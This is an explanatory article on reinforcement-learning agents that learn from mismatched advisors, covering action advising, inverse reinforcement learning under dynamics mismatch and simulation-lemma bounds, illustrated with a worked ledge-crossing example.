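# Learning from advisors built for a different body or task

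## What is a mismatched advisor?

An artificial agent learning a task from scratch makes many mistakes before it does anything useful, and on a real robot some of those mistakes are expensive. Engineers therefore let agents borrow behaviour from a simulator, a robot with another body, a person, or a model trained for a neighbouring task. The provider is the *advisor* and the borrowing agent is the *learner* (many papers say teacher and student). An advisor is mismatched when the setting it suits, the *source*, differs systematically from the *target*, the setting in which the learner has to act. Advice that is excellent in the source can be bad in the target, and the learner will get the same bad advice each time the same situation recurs.

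### The decision problem

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) uses mountain car, a standard test problem, as its running example. An underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill. At every time step, the agent sees the car's position and velocity and picks one of three actions: accelerate forward, accelerate backward, or do neither. The agent loses one point per step until the car arrives, so the best agent is the one that gets it there fastest.

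In symbols, this is a Markov decision process $\langle S, A, p, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states (here, pairs of position and velocity) and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Together, these probabilities make up the *dynamics*, which depend on both the agent's body and the world, so a stronger motor or ice on the hill changes them. $R$ is the reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

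A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability for each action in every state. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from some point on, and the *value* of a state is the return that a given policy can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state. State and action values both depend on the dynamics and the reward, so they are defined only for a particular problem. Reusing a value in another problem assumes that the dynamics and reward of the two problems match.

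### Three ways to learn, and what a learner can borrow

In trial-and-error learning, or reinforcement learning, the agent knows neither $p$ nor $R$. It acts, sees what happens, and adjusts its policy or its estimates of $Q$. It also has to try actions that look inferior, in case they are better, and this exploration is slow. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2011) put an agent in a maze whose solution was a winding path of 133 steps. Learning alone, the agent needed about 200,000 steps of experience to reach the goal reliably. A second agent that could also watch an expert walk the maze needed about 20,000.

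In imitation learning, the learner receives *demonstrations* instead of a reward. These are recorded sequences of states, usually with the actions taken in them. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Small prediction errors can lead the learner into states that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors, so the errors compound.

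In action advising, the learner learns by trial and error while an advisor suggests individual actions. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, assumed that neither agent knows the other's internal workings. In the basic version, the learner follows the advisor with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise chooses for itself. They stopped training their advisors after 20 episodes, well short of mastery, yet the advised learners still outperformed unadvised ones in a maze and in mountain car. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) describes an advisor by how often it gives advice and how accurate the advice is. These two numbers are convenient for experiments, but they don't show where the errors occur. If an advisor errs every time in the same tenth of states, the learner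 may never get past them, whereas random errors at the same rate would only be a nuisance.

Besides single actions and demonstrations, a learner can borrow a whole policy or value estimates. In *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (2026), the learner starts with a policy and value functions from the source, with no guarantee that they are good or that the two problems are similar. A learner can also borrow simulated records of state, action, reward and next state, and train on them as if they were its own experience. Taylor and Stone suggest that such low-level information may transfer between closely related tasks, while general rules and concepts may transfer between less similar ones.

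### Four kinds of mismatch

The first difference is in dynamics. A driver used to a small car sincerely advises someone driving a loaded lorry on when to brake, but the lorry stops too late. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) consider demonstrations from a robot arm with seven joints given to an arm with three. Some of the motions may be impossible for the smaller arm, so Cao and Sadigh score demonstrations for *feasibility*, whether the learner's own body can produce the change of state they show. A simulator is also a mismatched body. *RIFT* (2026) states that the same state and action can lead to different next states, even when the task and the scoring rule are identical.

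Differences of this kind are hard to avoid. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) defines *embodiment* as the sensing, shape, dynamics, motors and low-level control through which a robot interacts with the world, and notes that it varies even among robots of one design because of manufacturing tolerances, payloads and calibration. It also drifts as parts wear. Some differences require only different joint movements to produce the same motion. Others require a different strategy. For example, one robot may unfold a garment by shaking it, while a slower robot has to open it fold by fold.

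Dautenhahn and Nehaniv (2002), in *The Correspondence Problem*, observed that any claim that one agent has copied another assumes a mapping between the two. Between two people the mapping looks obvious, left arm to left arm, but dolphins that imitate humans lift their tails when the human lifts her legs. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, give the formal condition that if two agents begin in corresponding states and carry out corresponding sequences of actions, they must end in corresponding states. The mapping may be partial, so a robot without legs can still learn to wave, and one action of the demonstrator may correspond to several of the imitator's.

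A mismatch in reward arises when advisor and learner have different goals, as when someone who loves sea views recommends the coast road to somebody late for a ferry. Taylor and Stone built a pair of tasks in which an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn north or south and then stay. Only the northern end gives a reward in the source task, and only the southern end does in the target task. The best policies for the two tasks differ in just one state, but a learner that copies the source policy walks the corridor correctly, turns the wrong way at the junction and gets no reward.

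Neighbouring tasks cause the same problem on a larger scale, often with changed dynamics as well. *Gym-V* (2026), a suite of visual tasks for AI agents, includes tests of models trained in one domain on the others. In the worst cases, the models had learned a default strategy that worked in the source domain but was wrong in the target. Training on logic tasks raised scores on cognition tasks by 11.0 points, while training on cognition tasks raised logic scores by only 5.8, so a single "distance" between two tasks can't predict how well training on one will help with the other.

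Advisors can also differ from learners in information. A card player who can see every hand will play very well, but a pupil who copies the plays without seeing every hand will lose money. *Broad-Persistent Advising* includes a similar case in which an advisor trained to walk a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, guides a learner that observes only part of the state. Situations that call for different actions may look the same to the learner, even though the advisor can tell them apart.

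The last kind of mismatch is in ability, meaning skill at the task when body, goal and information are the same. (An agent with extra actions available effectively has a different body.) A chess coach whose pupil has overtaken her keeps marking good moves as mistakes. *RetireOPD* (2026) reports a case in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a language model carries out chores. A teacher model scored the learner's actions word by word. In one successful run, the learner correctly headed for the microwave, but the teacher gave that move a strongly negative score. This run was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that such conflicts occur but is little evidence of how often. A mismatch can also arise when the advisor is more skilled than the learner, since an expert's best move may depend on follow-up that a beginner can't manage.

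### Noisy advice and systematically wrong advice

All advisors are imperfect, and many imperfections do little lasting harm. Suppose that the right action in some situation is a number $a^*$, say a motor torque, and that each piece of advice equals $a^* + b + \varepsilon_i$. Here $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent from one occasion to the next, and $b$ is a constant offset. A learner that averages $n$ pieces of advice has an expected squared error of

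$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More data shrinks the second term, the noise, towards zero but leaves the first, the offset, unchanged. If the learner judges its certainty by how well the pieces of advice agree, it also grows steadily more confident in the wrong answer. This is the main difference between a noisy advisor and a mismatched one. In a real mismatch, the offset usually varies from state to state, and in many states it may be zero.

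Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) came close to isolating the effect in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object and raise it to a target position, using expert demonstrations in which they had corrupted states and actions with probability 0.2. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of mean zero, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 44.4% of the time. When they added a constant 0.4 to every corrupted entry, success fell to 8.8%. With evenly spread (uniform) noise, the same shift reduced success from 74.8% to zero.

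Although the offset also makes the errors larger, the drop in the Gaussian case seems to come mostly from their direction. When the noise had two peaks, at +0.4 and −0.4, the errors were about the same size but had no overall direction, and cloning succeeded 45.4% of the time, as often as under the smaller noise. Direction can't be the only factor, because success also fell to 17.8% under an undirected mixture of Gaussian and uniform noise.

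Adding advisors sometimes helps when more advice from one doesn't. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources*, study a learner that has recorded data from several sources, each a randomly altered version of the target. They prove that the learner needs enough samples in total and, separately, enough sources. For a task of $H$ steps and a tolerated loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of sources that cover each situation the best policy visits must be at least of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. With fewer sources, every algorithm loses more than $\varepsilon$ on some problems with probability at least one in eight, however much data each source supplies.

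The result assumes that the sources scatter around the target, so that their average is the target. This may be nearly true of a hundred hospitals with varying habits. But averaging a hundred copies of a seven-jointed arm does not produce an arm with three joints, and simulators that all leave out the same friction give similar results because they share the same error.

Price and Boutilier describe a learner that watches which states an expert passes through and assumes it can make the same moves. If it can't make one of them, it may greatly overestimate the value of the state where the expert made that move, and keep returning there to look for an action it doesn't have. More observation doesn't fix this, because the learner can be extremely confident, and correct, about what the expert did and still be unable to do it.

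### Measuring transfer

*Negative transfer* means that the learner ends up worse than if it had borrowed nothing, and *positive transfer* means the opposite. Either claim needs a comparison with a learner trained without advice. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made this exact for classifiers, and their definition carries over to agents if expected return $J$ in the target replaces prediction error. For a learning algorithm $L$, target experience $T$ and borrowed material $B$, the effect of the advice is

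$$\Delta = J\big(L(B, T)\big) - J\big(L(\varnothing, T)\big)$$

and transfer is negative when $\Delta < 0$. The same algorithm has to stand on both sides. Otherwise the difference may come from the algorithm and have nothing to do with the advice.

The sign of $\Delta$ also depends on how well the learner can do alone. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner with no labelled target data is close to guessing, so almost any source helps it, whereas a source that is only slightly off can harm a learner with plenty of such data. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from the video game Kangaroo, which the agent could learn almost perfectly by itself. The researchers then added the advice to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the estimated value of that action. The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb them again. The advice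 sounds harmless, but the way it was built into the learner's values caused the damage.

Taylor and Stone list five measures. *Jumpstart* is the gain in performance at the start of learning in the target, and *asymptotic performance* compares the two learners' final performance. *Total reward* is the area under the learning curve, and the *transfer ratio* divides the gain in that area by the unadvised learner's area. *Time to threshold* is how much sooner the advised learner reaches a chosen level of performance. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which leaves out time spent on source tasks, from strong transfer, which counts it. The weak standard is fair when the advisor already exists, but it overstates the benefit of a method that has to train its own advisor first.

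Measures of transfer can contradict one another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a value estimator pretrained on 64 robot tasks began with a much higher success rate on new scenes and objects than one trained from scratch, but it lost this lead after one round of further training and trailed from then on. Transfer was therefore positive when measured by jumpstart but negative when measured by later performance.

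Results from Atari games show how much the choice of source task can matter. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports scores on Pong for DQN, a standard deep-learning method for learning by trial and error. DQN scored 11.78 when trained from scratch, 5.89 after earlier training on Space Invaders, and 12.69 after Breakout, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. When the researchers trained much longer on the source game before switching, they saw only neutral or negative transfer. They suspect that many of the networks had lost *plasticity*, the capacity to go on learning. The robot researchers offer the same explanation for their estimator. If this is right, some of the measured negative transfer comes from lost plasticity and would appear even if the source task were a good match.

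## Why can advice that is right for the advisor be wrong for the learner?

Suppose a walker has to get past a gorge. A ledge takes 5 steps and a detour takes 15. Each step costs 1, and a fall from the ledge costs 100 and ends the trip. If the walker slips with probability $p$ on each ledge step, the expected cost of the ledge is

$$C(p) = \left[1-(1-p)^5\right]\left(100 + \frac{1}{p}\right)$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that the walker falls at some point. Multiplying it by 100 gives the expected damage, and multiplying it by $1/p$ gives the expected number of steps on the ledge.

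The best route depends on how often the traveler slips, so a route that is right for the advisor can be wrong for the learner. An advisor that slips on 0.1% of its steps incurs an average penalty of about 5.5 on the ledge, compared with 15 on the detour, so the ledge is the better route for it to recommend based on its own performance. A learner that slips on 3% of its steps would incur about 18.8 on the ledge and should take the detour, where its penalty is also 15. The two routes are equally good at a slip chance of about 2.1%. The best route differs even though the advisor and learner agree about the map, the goal and the penalty for a fall, and the advisor's estimate of its own penalty is exact.

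Following the advice raises the learner's average cost by 3.8 per trip, but single trips rarely show this. About 86% of the learner's crossings succeed, and each successful crossing has a cost of 5, which is 10 less than the detour. The learner has a 22% chance of crossing ten times in a row without falling, and after such a run its own experience seems to confirm the advice.

The reverse mismatch is safer but, in this example, leads to a larger loss. A clumsy advisor sends a sure-footed learner on the detour, and the learner loses 9.5 per trip. Because the learner never tries the ledge, it never discovers that the ledge is the better route for it.

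### An action value assumes what comes next

Advice can also go wrong between two agents with the same body. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that an advisor usually recommends the action with the highest value under its own policy $\pi$. That value is correct only if the learner goes on acting as the advisor would. If the learner takes the advised action and then returns to its own policy $\mu$, the advisor has misjudged the result by

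$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\mu}(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the advised action. This is the discounted gap between the two policies from the next state on. It tends to be widest early in training, when the learner most needs advice.

Suppose the learner is as sure-footed on the ledge as the advisor, with a slip chance of 0.1%. The advisor recommends the first ledge step, expecting a total of 5.5, counting steps and the risk of falling. The learner takes that step and one more, but then its half-trained policy makes it turn back and take the detour. Its total is about 19.3: two steps out, two back, 15 on the detour, and a little for the risk of falling. The right advice for this learner is to take the detour from the start, until it has learned to keep going along the ledge.

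Fachantidis and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, which people often play for short-term survival. An advisor that plans far ahead may send such a player into a position that helps only if the player carries out the rest of the plan. The researchers argue that an advisor should prefer actions that are good on average, whatever the learner does afterwards.

They tested advisors in Pac-Man by training five with different discount factors, from 0.05 to 0.999, and a sixth with R-learning, which uses no discount and judges actions by how far they raise reward above its long-run average. Each advisor then gave a beginner one piece of advice every four steps, up to 1,000 pieces. Playing alone, the agent with a discount of 0.9 scored highest, averaging 3,634 points, and the R-learning agent scored lowest, averaging 2,493. Yet the R-learning agent was among the best advisors and raised the average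 score of every type of learner. Advice could also hurt learners that shared the advisor's discount factor, as an advisor with a discount of 0.2 significantly lowered the scores of learners with the same discount.

The better advisors tended to be those whose own scores varied least relative to their average. In a follow-up with 30 identically configured advisors, the learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with this relative variation and +0.3 with the advisor's average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but the two are equal in size, so they give little reason to choose one measure over the other. The experiments fit the continuation problem but don't isolate it, since every learner received advice at the same interval. They do show that an advisor's own score is a poor guide to how well it advises.

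### From errors in the dynamics to errors in value

In the ledge example, the slip chance rises by only 2.9 percentage points, but the expected cost more than triples. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, is the standard result on how far such errors can spread. It compares one policy in two problems with the same states and actions but different dynamics and rewards.

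Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest distance between the two sets of next-state probabilities, found by adding up the absolute differences. On the ledge, 0.029 of probability moves from "safe" to "fallen", and both entries change, so the distance is 0.058. The lemma is

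$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. An error in reward reduces the return by at most $\epsilon_R$ per step, so the horizon enters once. An error in the dynamics sends up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states. Each time this happens, all future reward can be lost, which is worth up to one full horizon. The bound includes this loss at every step, so the horizon is squared in the dynamics term.

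With a discount of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the coefficient of $\epsilon_T$ is 4,950. Once a little over 1% of the probability is misplaced at each step, the lemma's error bound exceeds 100 and is therefore uninformative.

The trouble is that a walker can fall only once. On the five-step ledge, charging every step separately gives 5 × 0.029 × 100 = 14.5, close to the true difference of 13.3. On a ledge of 100 steps the same sum gives 290, although the damage from a fall can never exceed 100. Lobel and Parr therefore track how much of the two state distributions still overlaps. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which shrinks towards zero but can't go below it. Their bound is

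$$\left|V^{\pi}(s) - \hat V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

With a discount of 0.99 and no error in the reward, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Probability misplaced per step | Simulation lemma | Exact bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 2.9% | 287 | 74.2 | 100 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

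The newer bound can't be improved, because a problem with two states reaches it. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. In the true problem the agent stays in the rewarding state, but in the model it moves to the other state with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ per step and never returns. The worst case is therefore a small, repeated chance of an irreversible change, like the risk of falling at each step along a long ledge.

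For tiny errors the old lemma is nearly exact, and Lobel and Parr show that no other linear bound does better near zero. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites them for the claim that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is structurally tight, so progress has to come from training simulators towards a better objective. That claim is fair for small errors, but the table shows that the exact bound is much better for larger ones.

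Even the exact bound can be large, since an error of 1% per step may take away half of the total value. But it bounds the error in a policy's value, whereas a learner cares about how much it loses by choosing the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that finds the best policy in a wrong model loses at most twice the value error when it uses that policy in reality, and it may lose nothing. For example, if the learner slipped on 2% of its steps, the ledge's true penalty would be 14.4, far above the advisor's estimate of 5.5. The ledge would still be better than the detour, so the advice would still be right.

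### Inferring a goal from a demonstrator with other dynamics

If the advisor's actions suit only the advisor, a learner might do better to work out the advisor's goal and pursue it in its own way. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied this method when the demonstrator's dynamics $T^E$ differ from the learner's dynamics $T^L$.

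Viano and colleagues study a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the demonstrator's. The demonstrator acts optimally in its own world, and the learner sees only how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. The researchers leave out actions because a different body may need different actions to reach the same goal. The learner picks the most random policy that reproduces those visit frequencies in its own world. This rule, called maximum causal entropy, avoids assuming anything the demonstrations don't show.

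They compare this learner's policy $\pi_2$ with the policy $\pi_1$ that the same method would produce from a demonstrator with the learner's own dynamics. Measured by the true reward in the learner's world, the gap satisfies

$$\left|V^{\pi_1} - V^{\pi_2}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\, |R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d(T^L, T^E)$$

Here $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute size, and $d$ is the distance between next-state probabilities at the worst state and action. The argument for the bound is that reward depends only on the states visited, so a learner that reproduces the demonstrator's visits earns exactly what the demonstrator earns. The gap is therefore the difference between the most that can be earned in each world.

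Viano and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a start, a good end state worth 1 per step and a bad one worth −1. In the learner's world, one action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. The demonstrator always picks the good action, but in its world that action leads to the bad state with probability $\epsilon$. The learner reproduces the demonstrator's visits to the bad state by choosing the bad action with probability $\epsilon$, even though it could reach the good state every time.

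They call their bound tight because of this example, where the gap is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d$. The gap grows in proportion to the distance, as the bound allows, but it has one fewer factor of the horizon. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is 9,900 times the distance, while the gap in the example is 99 times the distance. Lobel and Parr's two-state problem includes the missing factor. If the demonstrator sometimes slips from a state worth 1 into a permanent state worth −1, and the learner could avoid slipping but copies how often the demonstrator does it, the gap approaches the full bound as the chance of slipping becomes small. So the bound is tight for very small mismatches, but like the simulation lemma, it soon exceeds the largest possible loss as the mismatch grows.

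The bound also assumes that the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's visits. A learner that slips on 3% of its steps can't reach the far end of the ledge as often as one that slips on 0.1%, whatever it does. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the more dangerous case in the ledge example, where the demonstrator is capable and the learner is clumsy.

As a remedy, Viano and colleagues propose training the learner with an opponent that takes over with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst available move. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the inferred reward and solving the game between learner and opponent under that reward, until the two *together* visit states as often as the demonstrator did. It then discards the opponent. In the three-state example, setting $1-\alpha$ equal to $\epsilon$ lets the opponent account for all the accidents, so the learner always picks the good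 action and the gap disappears. In general, when the demonstrator's visits can be reproduced, the guarantee is weaker than the standard method's because the bound gains a term proportional to $1-\alpha$.

The tests used four grid worlds, a fifth grid with a more complicated reward, and a continuous plane with a region to avoid. In the grids, agents sometimes jumped to a random cell instead of making their intended move, with a probability of 0 to 0.2 for the demonstrator and 0 to 0.1 for the learner. As the demonstrator's world became noisier, the standard method performed steadily worse, while the robust method's performance stayed close to that of an agent that knew the true reward. When the demonstrator's noise was low, the robust method was sometimes slightly worse. In the continuous world, the robust method also beat its standard counterpart.

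These results support the method for noisy demonstrators, with two reservations. The main comparisons show the best-performing value of $\alpha$ for each environment, which a user wouldn't know beforehand. Viano and colleagues recommend setting $1-\alpha$ to about half the distance between the dynamics. If the opponent is too weak, the steady decline returns, and if it is too strong, performance drops slightly. The noise was also spread evenly over the grid, whereas a real difference between bodies may matter in only a few places.

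### What a demonstration leaves open

Later work examined how far the inferred goal itself can be trusted. In the ledge example, an observer who sees the sure-footed walker take the ledge, and knows that walker's slip chance, can conclude only that the penalty for a fall is below about 2,006, because any higher penalty would make the detour better even for that walker. For the learner, whose slip chance is 3%, the detour is better once the penalty exceeds about 73. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether the learner should take the ledge or the detour.

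The problem gets worse if the observer is wrong about the walker. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe an inference method by the rule $f$ that it assumes the demonstrator uses to turn a reward into behaviour. The demonstrator really follows another rule $g$, so the method infers some reward $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. They count the method as robust only if every such $\hat R$ is close to $R^*$, using a distance that is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed rule can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

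Wrong dynamics are one such error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that when the inferred reward must have exactly the right optimal policies, nearly all the usual rules fail if the assumed dynamics or discount are wrong. It added that nearly correct assumptions would presumably give a nearly correct reward. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a small error in either the dynamics or the discount doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward.

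Advice that is right for the advisor can be wrong for the learner because rewards and penalties that cancel out on average for the advisor may not cancel out for the learner. Suppose each safe step on a ledge adds 1 to the reward and each fall subtracts 999. For an advisor with a 0.1% chance of slipping on each step, the two cancel exactly, so including them doesn't change its behaviour, and no number of its demonstrations can show whether they are included. For a learner with a 3% chance of slipping, they average a loss of 29 per step. Multiplying both values by a thousand still doesn't affect the advisor, but it makes the learner's loss a thousand times larger.

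This is compatible with the result of Viano and colleagues, whose loss grows only in proportion to the mismatch, because the two results measure different things. Viano's learner can recover a very inaccurate reward and still behave tolerably, because it only has to reproduce the advisor's state visits in the world where it inferred that reward. Skalse and Abate ask whether the reward would be safe to optimise. Viano and colleagues also give a bound for a learner that infers a reward in one world and optimises it in another. That bound grows with the square root of the distance between the worlds and the cube of the horizon, so it is much less reassuring about small differences.

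A learner that tries to infer both the demonstrator's dynamics and its goal may find that different combinations explain the same behaviour. A sure-footed walker who dreads falling and a clumsy one who doesn't mind could both cross a ledge in the same way. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even with a preference for simple explanations, a single data set isn't enough to recover both the reward and the rule that produces the behaviour.

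Varied demonstrations help more than additional ones of the same kind. If the walker takes the detour on an icy day when its chance of slipping is 3%, the penalty for a fall must be more than 73, which is enough to answer the learner's question. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. In the paper, the learner chooses the conditions for each demonstration, such as the friction or mass of an object. It first tries every available condition, then repeatedly picks the one in which the best behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

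The loss in the worst available condition then falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of conditions. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. But it needs accurate dynamics for every condition and a demonstrator whose behaviour is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the demonstrator falls short of that, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. The method is more useful to a laboratory that can change the friction of a table than to someone with a fixed archive of recordings.

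### What a practitioner can do with a bound

Using any of the bounds above requires the distance between two sets of dynamics, which engineers rarely know. Measuring it means trying actions in the states where a mistake does the most harm. The learner would need about 1,500 ledge steps, and would fall about 46 times, to distinguish a slip chance of 3% from the break-even point of 2.1% by two standard errors. Each fall carries a penalty of 100, and the knowledge reduces the average penalty by 3.8 per trip.

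An average distance is easier to estimate, but it can be badly misleading. In a world of 1,000 states, the advisor and learner might behave identically in all but one, where the advisor crosses safely and the learner always falls. The distance in that state is 2, the largest possible, but the average over all states is only 0.002. Someone who put that average into Lobel and Parr's bound, with a discount of 0.99, would expect the learner to lose at most 9 of a possible 100, but the learner loses nearly everything if the advisor's route begins in that state.

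*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the simulation lemma that measures a model's error under the policy that collected the data, and adds a term for how far the evaluated policy departs from that one. This error is closer to what engineers can measure, but the added term matters most for borrowed behaviour. For example, records from walkers who always took the detour may yield an excellent model of the detour, but they contain no data about the ledge that the advisor recommends.

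The bounds are more useful for deciding which states to check than for predicting a loss. They point to states on the advised route where the two bodies may respond differently and a mistake can't be undone. For each of these, the engineer can calculate how large the difference would have to be before the advice changed, as with the 2.1% on the ledge. Showing that a robot slips on far fewer than 2% of its steps, or on far more, is often easier than measuring its slip chance exactly.

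## How can a learner use an advisor trained for a neighbouring task?

Engineers often want to use an agent trained for one task as an advisor in the next, without first measuring where the two tasks differ. *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, concludes that reuse works best when the source and target share meaningful structure, but the learner usually has to find out during training which parts they share. Methods for doing this grew out of a simpler problem, in which the advisor and learner have the same task and the only difficulty is that advice is scarce.

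### Spending a limited budget

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a trained agent watch a beginner and suggest an action at most $n$ times. They limited the advice and let the advisor see only the learner's states and actions because they wanted methods that might also work with human pupils, who have limited patience.

The simplest scheme, early advising, spends the whole budget in the first $n$ states. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters, which the advisor judges from its own action values:

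$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The advisor gives advice only when $I(s)$ reaches a threshold, so it stays silent when every action leads to about the same return and $I(s)$ is near zero. In mistake correcting, the learner also announces its next action, and the advisor intervenes only if it would have acted differently. Fachantidis and colleagues object that nobody playing a computer game could be expected to announce each move. Predictive advising avoids the need for announcements by training a classifier on the learner's recent behaviour to guess its next action.

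In Pac-Man, the advisor could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Torrey and Taylor described the game to each agent using either 16 simple features or 7 carefully engineered ones. Agents learned to score about 2,600 points with the simple features and about 3,800 with the engineered ones. When advisor and learner used the same features, importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising also beat importance advising, although the advisor's guesses were right only 79% of the time with one set of features and 86% with the other.

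The mixed pairs are closer to the present problem. Advisors that scored 2,600 sped up learners that could eventually reach 3,800, provided the advisors used mistake correcting or predictive advising, and the learners went on to outscore them. No pairing harmed the learner. When the higher-scoring kind of agent advised the lower-scoring kind, it guessed the learner's next move correctly only 61% of the time, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each advisor and reported the best one for each pair, so someone who has to choose a threshold in advance would probably see smaller gains.

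All four schemes assume that the advisor's action is correct. On the ledge from the previous section, an advisor with a 0.1% chance of slipping gives the choice of route an importance of 9.5 and recommends the ledge. For a learner with a 3% chance of slipping, the detour is better by 3.8. Importance advising would use part of its budget on this choice, and mistake correcting would intervene only when the learner had correctly chosen the detour. More generally, once a learner has found better actions than its advisor's, mistake correcting picks out exactly those actions and replaces them with the advisor's.

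The budget limits the damage to $n$ bad moves, as long as none of them is irreversible. Torrey and Taylor's learners also treat advice as lucky exploration and update their value estimates from what happens next, so they can discover that a suggestion was bad.

An advisor could learn when to give advice instead of relying on a threshold. Fachantidis and colleagues reward it for each piece of advice by the difference in value between its best action and the action the learner would have taken. If the learner's action is unknown, they use the worst available action instead. The advisor gets no reward when it gives no advice. However, this reward is calculated from the advisor's own values, which are already wrong about how the learner will continue. In a new task, they may also be wrong about the task itself, so the advisor could learn to give advice at the wrong times.

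### Introspective Action Advising

*Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning* (Campbell, Guo and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the best policy for the source task is also best for the target task. The learner follows any advice it gets, so the advisor must recognise when to withhold it. Advice counts as beneficial if it leads to more reward from the current state than the learner's own action would. The advisor can't observe this directly, so it checks whether the state's value is about the same as it was in the source task.

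The advisor arrives with a policy and a value function $V^{\text{old}}$, both from the source. The method copies the value function and continues to train the copy, $V^{\text{new}}$, on the returns that the learner collects in the target. The original stays fixed. The advisor may give advice in a state only if

$$\left|V^{\text{old}}(s) - V^{\text{new}}(s)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

At the start, the copy is identical to the original, so the difference is zero and every state would pass the test. A burn-in period therefore gives the copy time to adjust before the test takes effect. As training goes on, the advisor gives advice less and less often, even in states that pass, until the learner acts alone.

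Without that decay, a learner may look more capable than it is. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, the four-legged robot that sees only part of its state reached an average reward of about 2,500 per episode while its advisor guided it, but about 1,400 when it acted alone.

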